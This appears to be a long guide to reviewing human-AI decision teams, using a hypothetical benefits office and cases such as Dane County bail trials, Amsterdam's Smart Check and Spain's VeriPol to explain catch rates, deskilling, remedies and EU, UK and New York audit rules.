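The catch rate is still uncertain because it also depends on how many errors are hidden among the agreements. Finding six wrong decisions in a sample of 200 is consistent with about 320 to 1,470 missed errors in the year, and so with a catch rate of about 25% to 60%. To narrow this range, the reviewer should draw more of the sample from agreements, particularly where errors are likely, such as recommended refusals and claims where the AI's score was close to its cut-off.

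### Outcomes that nobody sees

Re-decision can show whether a decision fitted the evidence in the file. But sometimes the right decision depends on facts that emerge later. If the office approves a self-employed person's claim, a check at the end of the year may show that they earned too much to qualify. If it refuses the claim, nobody makes that check, so nobody learns what it would have shown. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

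This missing information can make a harsh office look accurate. If caseworkers began refusing every doubtful claim, the office would find fewer wrong approvals and its recorded error rate would fall, even if most of the people it refused were entitled to the money.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to compare people's decisions with and without an AI despite the missing outcomes. The method randomly selects the cases in which the person sees the AI's recommendation. A person still makes every decision, so the method is possible even where the law forbids automated decisions. Suppose the benefits office tried this for a year, with these results.

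| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and later found eligible | 7,680 | 7,320 |
| Approved, and later found ineligible | 600 | 480 |
| Refused, so eligibility unknown | 3,720 | 4,200 |
| Total claims | 12,000 | 12,000 |

Because chance divided the claims, each group should contain about the same number of eligible people, although nobody knows what that number is. When caseworkers saw the recommendation, they approved 360 more eligible people, so they must have wrongly refused about 360 fewer. They also wrongly approved 120 more. Overall, the recommendations prevented about 240 errors, or 2% of 12,000 claims. In general,

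change in team error = change in wrong approvals − change in right approvals,

with each change expressed as a share of the claims in its group. The method cannot show how many wrong refusals the office makes, but it can show how many the recommendations add or prevent. It needs a lot of data. Even with a full year of claims, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so a two-month trial would probably miss an effect of this size.

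The method relies on several assumptions. Every claim must have some chance of being in either group, and its group must depend only on chance or on facts known beforehand. The recommendation must affect the outcome only through the decision. This might not hold if a caseworker told a claimant about a poor score and the claimant changed their behaviour as a result. A recommendation on one claim must also not influence the decision on another. This last assumption is the most doubtful in a benefits office, where caseworkers may apply what they learn from the AI to claims without a recommendation. Decisions in the two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would understate what the AI contributes.

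Comparing the team with the AI alone is harder, because the AI decided no claims by itself in the trial. Outcomes are missing for claims that the AI would have approved but the caseworker refused. The reviewer can only calculate a best and a worst case, by assuming that all of these claimants were eligible or that none were. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the randomised groups to narrow this range, which is narrowest when people and the AI mostly agree.

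The office could fill some of the gaps by picking thirty refused claims at random each month and investigating them fully, by telephoning employers and asking claimants for missing documents. It would have to tell the claimants why it was asking and pay those who turned out to be eligible. This would uncover some wrong refusals that neither an appeal nor the original file would reveal, though it would not show everything that might have happened if the claims had been approved.

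### A trial of a pretrial risk score

Ben-Michael and colleagues tried their method on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must deposit money (cash bail). A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Further rules turn the three scores into a recommendation, which the judge received in randomly selected cases.

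The analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The researchers present it as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final result. They used only first arrests to reduce the chance that a recommendation in one case had influenced another.

The PSA influenced the judge somewhat. The judge's decisions differed from its recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen them and in about 25% when the judge had. Where they differed, the PSA was usually harsher. But seeing the recommendations did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whichever of the three risks the researchers used to define them. In cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, the researchers found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at overriding it correctly.

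The PSA alone would probably have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have demanded cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it. How much this matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For violent crime, they favour the judge even if it is only 0.35 times as bad. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the PSA.

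They also looked for the best rule for when to show the judge the recommendation. With new crimes as the outcome, the best rule was to show it only for people with high scores on all three risks. Even this rule would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point, compared with never showing it.

A language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the PSA's inputs. This is weak evidence of what a current system could do, because Llama 3 is now an old model and it saw none of the other details available at a hearing. But the comparison shows that researchers can use data from a finished trial to assess an AI that played no part in it, which is a practical strength of the method.

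Under this definition, whether a decision is wrong depends only on what the person would have done after release on a signature. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for someone who would have missed court with or without it, even though it achieved nothing. Cash bail is also not the same as detention, because some people pay it and go home.

### Differences between groups of people

A team can decide well on average and still treat one group of claimants badly. Leaving a characteristic out of the AI's inputs does not prevent this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that risk scores do not use race, but most use age, and Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones. Ignoring sex can also harm women, because a score that treats them like men may overestimate their risk of reoffending. In Dane County, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail particularly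 often for people who were not white. But showing the judge the PSA's recommendation did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions for white or non-white people, or for men or women.

The reviewer should calculate the AI's error rate, the catch rate and the team's error rate for each group. Suppose that in the benefits office where 900 of the 960 overrides are right, a tenth of the claimants are self-employed.

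| | Self-employed | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,400 | 21,600 |
| Wrong recommendations | 300 (12.5%) | 900 (4.2%) |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 180 (60%) | 720 (80%) |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions by the team | 120 (5.0%) | 240 (1.1%) |

The caseworkers reduced errors for both groups and narrowed the gap in error rates from 8.3 to 3.9 percentage points. But self-employed people are 4.5 times as likely as others to get a wrong decision from the team, whereas they would have been three times as likely with the AI alone. The office's defenders and critics could each cite the comparison that suits them, so a reviewer should publish the error rates themselves, with separate figures for wrong refusals and wrong approvals.

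A random sample of 400 claims would include only about 40 from self-employed people, with perhaps two wrong decisions among them. To learn much about a small group, reviewers have to draw a separate sample from it and reweight the results as before. If they compare many groups, one may look unusual by chance, so they should check any unusual result with a new sample from that group.

Missing outcomes can also distort comparisons between groups. If people who speak little English rarely appeal, the office will discover few of its mistakes about them and may appear from its records to treat them unusually well. Blind re-decision avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

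### Loss of skill

A team's performance can change even if the AI does not. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI for pulmonary embolism. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Over the same period, monthly scans per radiologist nearly doubled.

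The fall in rejections could reflect justified trust or a lack of time. Patient deaths did not change, which is reassuring, but many things affect whether a patient dies, so a modest rise in missed clots might not show up in that figure. The figures also don't show whether the radiologists had become worse at reading scans on their own, which would require measuring their performance without the AI.

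The best-known evidence of skill loss is a 2025 colonoscopy study from Poland, in which doctors working without AI found fewer growths after clinics had introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study compared 795 procedures from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, performed by 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for other factors, but seasonal changes could explain some of it.

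A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

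| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's odds of finding a polyp differed significantly from their original odds, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The odds were 1.03 times the original for the inexperienced doctors (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 times for the experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). Apparently, the doctors neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

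The Polish study's adjusted figure was 0.69, below both Norwegian intervals, so chance alone does not obviously explain the difference. But the studies tested slightly different things. The Polish doctors worked at clinics where the AI had become part of routine practice, and they may have relaxed a little when it was off. The Norwegian doctors knew it was gone. They had also used it for only about 100 procedures or more each, and the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The Norwegian result makes rapid and general skill loss less likely, but it cannot rule out a decline over several years.

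Some commentators treat the decline as established. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay able to oversee an AI only through practice, which the AI takes away, so better systems may lead to weaker oversight. The paper's evidence is weaker than its tone suggests. Its main practical recommendation is that people regularly work without the AI, as caseworkers in the benefits office already do when they enter provisional decisions unaided.

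The office could also use those provisional decisions to measure the caseworkers' skill. Each year, experts could re-decide a sample of the claims and calculate how often the caseworkers were wrong without help. Small samples will reveal only large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, the office would need to check nearly 700 claims in each of the two years it compares. It could instead pool several years and look for a steady trend.

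The reviewer should separate caseworkers who decided claims before the AI arrived from those who joined later, because the first group may lose a skill that the second may never acquire. If experienced staff leave, the office's error rate without the AI could rise even though no caseworker has got worse.

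## Turning findings into changes

Suppose seeded cases show that the benefits office's caseworkers catch only 40% of the AI's errors. The head of operations may agree that this is bad but still not know what to do, because the figure does not show why caseworkers miss the errors or who should fix the problem.

### What a usable finding contains

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) suggest recording five things about a finding: the standard the organisation should meet, what the auditors observed instead, the root cause if they can establish it, the effect, and how serious it is. The evidence must allow another competent person to repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. Auditors and managers also need to agree who will act and by when. Reviewers of a decision team should also record how uncertain the finding is, because they often work from small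 samples, and how to test whether the remedy worked, because it may fail.

| Part of the finding | Benefits office |
|---|---|
| Standard | Caseworkers catch at least half of the AI's wrong recommendations to refuse |
| Evidence | They caught 80 of 200 seeded errors: 28 of 100 wrong refusals and 52 of 100 wrong approvals |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 33% to 47% overall, and 20% to 37% for wrong refusals; natural errors may be harder to spot |
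| Harm | About 1,200 wrong decisions a year: 720 AI errors that caseworkers accept and 480 right recommendations that they override |
| Owner | Head of operations |
| Deadline | Cause established within a month; re-test within a year |
| Test | In new seeded cases, caseworkers catch more than half of the wrong refusals, and wrong overrides do not increase |

It is easy to complete an action without testing whether it worked. An office could run a training course on time, tick off the action and still catch only 40% of errors. The Institute of Internal Auditors therefore suggests tracking how many completed actions achieve the desired outcome.

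### Matching remedies to causes

The same catch rate can have several causes, which need different remedies.

| What the reviewer finds | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes the same error in every office | A fault in the model | Retrain the model, and withdraw it for that type of claim until a new version passes |
| Caseworkers spot errors when they decide first, but not after seeing the recommendation | The recommendation steers them | Show it later |
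| They miss more errors in busy weeks | Too many claims | Cut the caseload |
| They miss one kind of error however much time they have | A gap in knowledge | Train them on real examples |
| Most of their overrides are wrong, even after other remedies | The human step adds more errors than it removes | Restrict overrides or remove the step |
| People alone do better than the team | The AI makes decisions worse | Return to manual decisions |

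A change that does not address the cause of a problem can make it worse. If caseworkers miss errors because they have too many claims to decide, a two-day training course gives them two fewer days to work on those claims.

Software repairs can also be slow. Liss and Pradhan (2024), in *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*, report that some fixes to the systems American states use for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, take years. Meanwhile, people risk losing access to health care and food. The ICO suggests agreeing on a fallback in advance, with a set period for developers to correct the fault. The benefits office would need enough staff to decide claims manually during that period. If a claim takes 40 minutes without the AI instead of 33, manual decisions would add 2,800 hours a year, the work of about two more caseworkers.

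### Whether to remove the human step

Caseworkers in the benefits office add as many errors as they remove, so the office could always follow the AI without making more mistakes. This would free 13,200 hours of caseworkers' time for other work, such as helping claimants gather documents. If only 300 of the year's 960 overrides were right, removing the human step would mean 360 fewer wrong decisions.

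Human review may also do little to protect people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, civil servants had to review people an algorithm had flagged as fraud risks. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the civil servants had no information about why the system had given someone a high score.

But an average measured before anyone has tried a remedy is a weak reason to remove people, because caseworkers might do much better with more time or a different screen. Their overrides also help show when the model has started to fail, and the office needs people who can still decide claims if it has to withdraw the AI.

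Accuracy does not settle questions of accountability and dignity. Someone who has lost their rent money may reasonably want to explain circumstances that the form had no box for to a person who can change the decision and has to answer for it. Two processes with the same error rate can differ greatly in how well they allow this. However, a caseworker who confirms a refusal in eight minutes hardly gives the claimant a hearing, and contact with officials can itself be humiliating. In a thesis by Kersing (2026), a speaker named Ceylan describes Dutch welfare as a trap that leaves people more damaged, and calls case managers "control freaks". The argument from dignity therefore supports giving claimants a proper hearing, not merely requiring an official's signature.

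The benefits office should therefore try other remedies first. If caseworkers still only add errors, it could let the AI approve simple claims where the law allows, and have a person with enough time handle every refusal. Amsterdam is more cautious with local tax relief. Since July 2025, a tool has identified the requests that qualify, but staff still make the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*.

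### One full cycle in the benefits office

The governance committee must first decide what to do while it looks for the cause. The terms of reference require it to suspend recommendations on the affected type of claim, but here caseworkers miss errors on every type, so it would have to suspend all recommendations. Without the AI, caseworkers would be wrong on 10% of claims, which would double the number of wrong decisions to 2,400 a year. The committee records why it is departing from the terms. It then asks for a second caseworker to read, before the letter goes out, any recommended refusal that a colleague confirmed in under ten minutes.

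According to the log, caseworkers spend a median of 8 minutes on recommended refusals, but 24 minutes when the software hides the recommendation at first. They have 33 minutes available, so lack of time is not the obvious cause. In interviews, several say that once they see "refuse", they look for the reason and stop when they find one. This suggests that caseworkers see the recommendation too early, but only a trial can show whether showing it later helps.

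For three months, the software randomly assigns each of 6,000 claims to one of two screens. One shows the recommendation at once, and the other hides it until the caseworker has entered a provisional decision. The second screen must hide approvals as well as refusals, or a hidden recommendation would always mean "refuse". The reviewer seeds each group with 100 wrong refusals and counts the first caseworker's decision, before any second reading. Experts also re-decide 100 real overrides from each group to check that caseworkers are not simply rejecting more recommendations of every kind.

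| | Recommendation shown at once | Recommendation hidden at first |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded wrong refusals caught | 30 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Real overrides | 120 of 3,000 claims | 150 of 3,000 claims |
| Sampled overrides that were right | 50 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Estimated wrong overrides | 60 | 59 |

The catch rate rises by 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 39, and wrong overrides hardly change. The new screen adds four minutes to the average claim, which still fits within the time available. The committee adopts the screen for all claims, and the head of operations drops a target that rewarded caseworkers for closing claims early.

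Six months later, the independent audit committee repeats the test with new seeded cases. Caseworkers catch 116 of 200 wrong refusals (58%, with an interval of 51% to 65%). They catch 55 of 100 wrong approvals, about the same share as before. A fresh sample of overrides shows no increase in wrong ones. These results meet the test for closing the finding, so the committee closes it.

If the AI's natural errors divide evenly between refusals and approvals, and caseworkers catch them as often as the seeded ones, they will miss about 520 a year. Together with about 480 wrong overrides, that still leaves about 1,000 wrong decisions a year, down from 1,200. The audit committee therefore opens a new finding about the wrong overrides, with its own owner and deadline.

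### The people behind the wrong decisions

A better screen does not help people the office has already refused. Of the 1,200 wrong decisions in the year, the office can identify only the 106 that experts found when they re-decided 400 claims. It should correct those at once and then look for the others.

The 960 claims on which caseworkers overrode the AI are a better place to start re-deciding than the 23,040 on which they agreed with it. About half of the overrides are wrong, and re-deciding them all would take 528 hours. Re-deciding all the agreements would take about 12,700 hours, almost a full year's work for the whole office. The refusals that the AI recommended and caseworkers confirmed in a few minutes should come next. After each batch, the reviewer can re-decide a random sample of the remaining claims to estimate how many mistakes are left.

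Within each batch, the office should review refusals first. A different caseworker should decide each case again, blind, and the office should pay any money owed from the original date. If the office wrongly approved a claim, it may have to stop future payments, but it should not demand money back from someone who answered honestly.

The office should not wait for claimants to appeal. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid but lost out on it in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system. She had managed a bank and was good with technology, yet it took her months to get the decision reversed, and she several times wanted to give up.

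Everyone whose refusal might be affected should get a letter that explains what went wrong, how the office used the AI, when to expect a new decision and how to appeal against it. The time limit for an appeal should start again, since claimants could not have known about the problem before. The office should test the letter on a few claimants and telephone people who do not reply, because letters can fail too. Pradhan and Liss (2024), in *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, found that Deloitte-run Medicaid systems had produced notices with mistakes and sent paperwork to wrong addresses.

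### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam tested Smart Check on real welfare applications and then abandoned it. The system scored each application to help decide which ones to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

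The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory group that included benefit recipients, advised the city to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but carried on.

In an early test, Amsterdam's welfare fraud model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the bias reversed. An audit by journalists, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag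 women than men. The pilot also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. The score that triggered an investigation was probably too low, and the city could easily have raised it, but the bias had no simple fix.

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, an outside researcher advising the city, recommended that it stop using the algorithm, according to the city's project account on openresearch.amsterdam. Staff wanted another year to improve the model, but later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination.

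Outside scrutiny probably contributed, but the city's own measurements were decisive. The Participation Council had objected 20 months earlier, but the project continued. The journalists published their audit in 2025, too late to affect the decision. Groot Wassink later told the city council that critics would rightly have attacked him over a biased algorithm, so he expected the public to hold him to account.

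The city went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Perhaps no process could have met the alderman's condition. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible. An organisation that withdraws an AI should hold the manual process to the same standard, or it may replace one bias with another.

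### When reviewers disagree or managers reject a finding

Accounts of how well Smart Check worked still conflict. openresearch.amsterdam describes the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports found that it was barely more likely to pick out applications that deserved investigation. The pilot cannot show which account is right because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. The benefits office avoids this problem by randomly assigning claims to the old and new screens.

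Reviewers should first work out what they disagree about. The developer may point out that the model is right on 95% of claims, while the audit committee objects that caseworkers catch only 40% of its errors, and both can be correct. If they dispute a fact, they can agree, before anyone sees the results, on a new sample and who will judge it. If they disagree about how much harm is acceptable, more data will not help, and the board has to decide. If one reviewer reports a catch rate of 40% and another reports 70%, they should not settle on a figure in between, because nobody has measured it. Any temporary protection for claimants should stay in place until they resolve the dispute.

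Managers may reject a finding. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' rules, auditors need not change their results without a valid reason, and both sides must be able to state their positions. The head of operations should reply in writing within, say, 30 days and say whether they object to the evidence, the cause or the remedy. A lack of money is a reason to propose a cheaper remedy, but it does not make the finding wrong.

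If managers accept a risk that the auditor thinks is greater than the organisation will tolerate, the auditor must raise it with senior management and then, if necessary, the board. The record should include the managers' reasons, the date and the name of the person who accepted the risk. If the board also refuses to act and the decisions may be unlawful, the reviewers should go to the regulator. Some disputes end in court, as in February 2020, when a court ruled that SyRI, a fraud detection system used by the Dutch government, breached human rights and privacy law (DutchNews.nl, *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law*, 2020).

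A disputed finding should still appear in the independent audit committee's public report, and the office should correct any earlier public claims that no longer hold. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists the system as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

### VeriPol and the limits of outside scrutiny

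In 2018 Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol, software that used the wording of a robbery report to estimate whether it was false. The developers had trained it on 1,122 reports, 588 of them false. But in 2019 police analysed 49,702 reports with it and judged only 2,338, or about 5%, to be false, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol*. Similarly, more than half of the examples in Smart Check's training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

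The main evidence for VeriPol came from a pilot in 2017, in which complainants confessed to lying in 84% of the reports it had marked as false. This figure does not measure how many false reports VeriPol missed. Officers may also have pressed complainants harder because the software had flagged their reports.

Outsiders had questioned VeriPol for years. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* warned in 2020 that its effectiveness was unclear. A university team examined it for a human rights organisation in *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues, 2024). The Spanish edition, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), describes VeriPol as the least documented of the three tools studied, and many of the conclusions about it as no more than conjecture.

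The public evidence does not show whether outside scrutiny led police to stop using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. They stopped a few weeks after the university report came out and three months after the EU's AI Act was published, so one or both may have played a part. The interior ministry gave a different reason, that VeriPol was not valid in court proceedings. Police had also largely abandoned the tool before the university report appeared, as use fell by 92% between 2019 and 2022, to 3,762 reports. However, they may have known about the criticisms earlier, because the researchers had finished their work in November 2022 and had received some data from the police.

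The two governments treated outsiders differently. Amsterdam could not legally share data on individual applicants, so officials ran the journalists' code on the real data and sent back totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. Spain's interior ministry refused Civio's request for VeriPol's technical documents. Spain's transparency authority, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno (2023), upheld Civio's complaint, but the ministry then supplied only links to press releases. When Civio asked again in December 2024, the ministry said police had stopped using the tool, and it refused to release figures on its use. Without those records, outsiders cannot find out how many people police wrongly suspected of lying because of VeriPol, or whether anyone has reopened their cases.

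## How these reviews fit AI audit law and standards

Outsiders get records more easily when a law requires an organisation to keep them and show them to someone. Many rules for auditing AI now exist, but most audits under them examine a model or the organisation around it, and not the decisions people make with the AI's help.

Some audits test a model's outputs. Others check an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines that govern its use of AI. A newer kind examines the safety practices of a whole AI company, but very few audits examine the human-AI decision team.

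| Scheme | What it examines | What it asks about the person who decides | Must anyone measure the team's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audit | Model | Nothing | No |
| EU conformity assessment | Model and its developer's documents | Whether the system lets people oversee it | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Management system | Whether the organisation has assigned roles and trained staff | Only if the organisation makes this a goal |
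| White House Accord | An AI company's safety practices | Nothing about customers' staff | No |
| EU duties on deploying organisations | Team, in part | Whether the person has competence, training and authority | No |
| UK test of meaningful human involvement | Team, in part | Whether the person could really influence the decision | No |

The ICO's audit toolkit comes closest to being an exception, since it expects organisations to test human reviewers' decisions against a target accuracy, but it is guidance and not a legal duty. A benefits office could meet every requirement in the table that applies to it even if its caseworkers caught only 40% of the AI's errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system from an examination of one part. The paper applies the term to AI companies, but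 someone who concludes that an office decides claims well because its model is sound makes the same mistake.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the benefits office's system would be on it if the office were in the EU. The Act exempts a listed system that does not materially influence decisions, such as one that only prepares files, unless it profiles people. A developer claiming the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see them, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. A reviewer should also ask for that document. The office can test the developer's claim by hiding the system's recommendation in a random share of cases and seeing whether decisions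 change.

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the deploying organisation.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | What a review of the team should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it | Seeded cases, to see whether people do these things |
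| Article 26(2) | Deploying organisation | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | A comparison of the time available with the time a claim needs |
| Article 26(5) | Deploying organisation | Monitor the system as its instructions describe, and report risks and serious incidents | A sample of claims on which the caseworker and the AI agreed |
| Article 26(6) | Deploying organisation | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | The caseworker's own first view, which those logs may not contain |
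| Article 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Final decisions and later outcomes from each office |

Article 14 mostly regulates design. A developer can satisfy it with clear warnings, an override button and a good manual, even if the caseworkers rarely use the button. Whether oversight works in practice depends more on Article 26, but that article sets no minimum catch rate or review time.

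The six-month minimum for logs is too short for an annual review. If the benefits office deleted its logs after six months, a reviewer who arrived at the end of the year would find none for the first 12,000 claims. The Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose makes one appropriate, and an office whose claimants can appeal a year later has a good reason to keep its logs longer.

Article 26(5) could also limit what a governance committee may do after a bad finding. If the office has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights when used as instructed, it must tell the developer and the national regulator and suspend its use. The committee in the hypothetical office kept the recommendations after seeded cases showed a catch rate of 40%, because manual decisions would have doubled the number of errors. It is unclear whether a low catch rate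 alone would count as such a danger. A committee in the EU would need legal advice before making the same choice.

Article 72 requires the developer to monitor the system after release and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including that people can oversee it effectively. Accuracy data without a record of overrides would give little evidence of effective oversight, so a developer could reasonably ask its customers for both. The Act does not require the developer to find out whether the final decisions were right.

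Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong. Green similarly proposed that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, but also wanted evidence that the planned oversight works. When the benefits office updates its assessment, it could add its first seeded-case results.

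### Who checks conformity, and from when

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. For a benefits system, the developer carries out the assessment alone. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match those documents. A certificate from an outside body is required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. Even for such products, according to the European Union's amending regulation, a high-risk AI component does not automatically require an outside assessor if product law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply).

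The developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes that the developer foresaw and documented in the first assessment do not count. A routine update could therefore avoid a new assessment even if it added hundreds of errors of a kind that caseworkers have never seen. The office should run its own comparison of the old and new versions, whether or not the developer classes the update as a substantial modification.

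These duties do not apply yet. According to the amending regulation, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies made compliance harder than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that, under the amended Article 113, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. A benefits system counts as stand-alone. The Act as first adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so an office with an older system should check which date now applies to it.

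The amendments, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, also make changes that matter to reviewers before then. Organisations must take measures to help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they do. The separate duty to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems remains. The amendments also extend an exceptional permission to deploying organisations, which may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A reviewer who wants to compare wrong refusals between ethnic groups could use recorded data under those safeguards, instead of guessing ethnicity from names as some recruitment companies did.

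The European Commission's AI Office supervises an AI system when one company, or companies in the same group, built both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. National authorities still supervise most organisations that buy the system. A reviewer who finds a fault in the model and an excessive caseload among the buyer's staff may therefore have to report them to different authorities.

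### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an individual decision is solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in taking it. An organisation that makes a solely automated decision with a serious effect on someone must tell them about it, let them respond to it and contest it, and give them access to a person who can intervene.

The ICO published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. The draft takes the same approach as the ICO's work on recruitment, where a manager's quick glance at a low-scoring candidate did not count. A reviewer should check for a later version before relying on the draft's wording.

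A person can pass this test and still decide badly. A caseworker who reads the whole file, thinks about it for half an hour and wrongly refuses the claim has been meaningfully involved. The test also applies to each decision separately, so reviewing a sample doesn't identify everyone affected. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 7,000 claims a year, caseworkers confirm nearly all of them, and a reviewer finds no meaningful involvement in 30 of 200 sampled files. The best estimate is that about 1,050 people received solely automated refusals, with a plausible range of roughly 750 to 1,450, but the office can identify only the 30 in the sample. Until it fixes the process, it should therefore offer the safeguards to everyone whose refusal followed the AI's recommendation.

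The first views and reasons in the office's log would help it prove involvement.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the best-known laws requiring an outside AI audit. It bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor.

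The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, as in the four-fifths rule. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This may miss disparities among the top scorers, since an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could exclude a group that does well enough around the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

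The audit covers the tool's output but not what managers do with it. Suppose a tool recommends 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.90. Managers then interview 400 of the recommended men but only 180 of the women. The ratio for the whole process is 0.18 ÷ 0.40, or 0.45, but the published audit would still show 0.90. Managers could also correct a biased tool, and the audit wouldn't show that either. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Employers can sometimes share an audit based on data from several companies, so the figures may include little data on any one employer's candidates.

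Under the city's rules, the law also applies only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions that people reached from other evidence. An employer that believes its managers weigh the score as one factor among many can decide, without testing that belief, that it needs no audit. The British employers in the ICO's inquiry believed much the same thing, and many were probably wrong.

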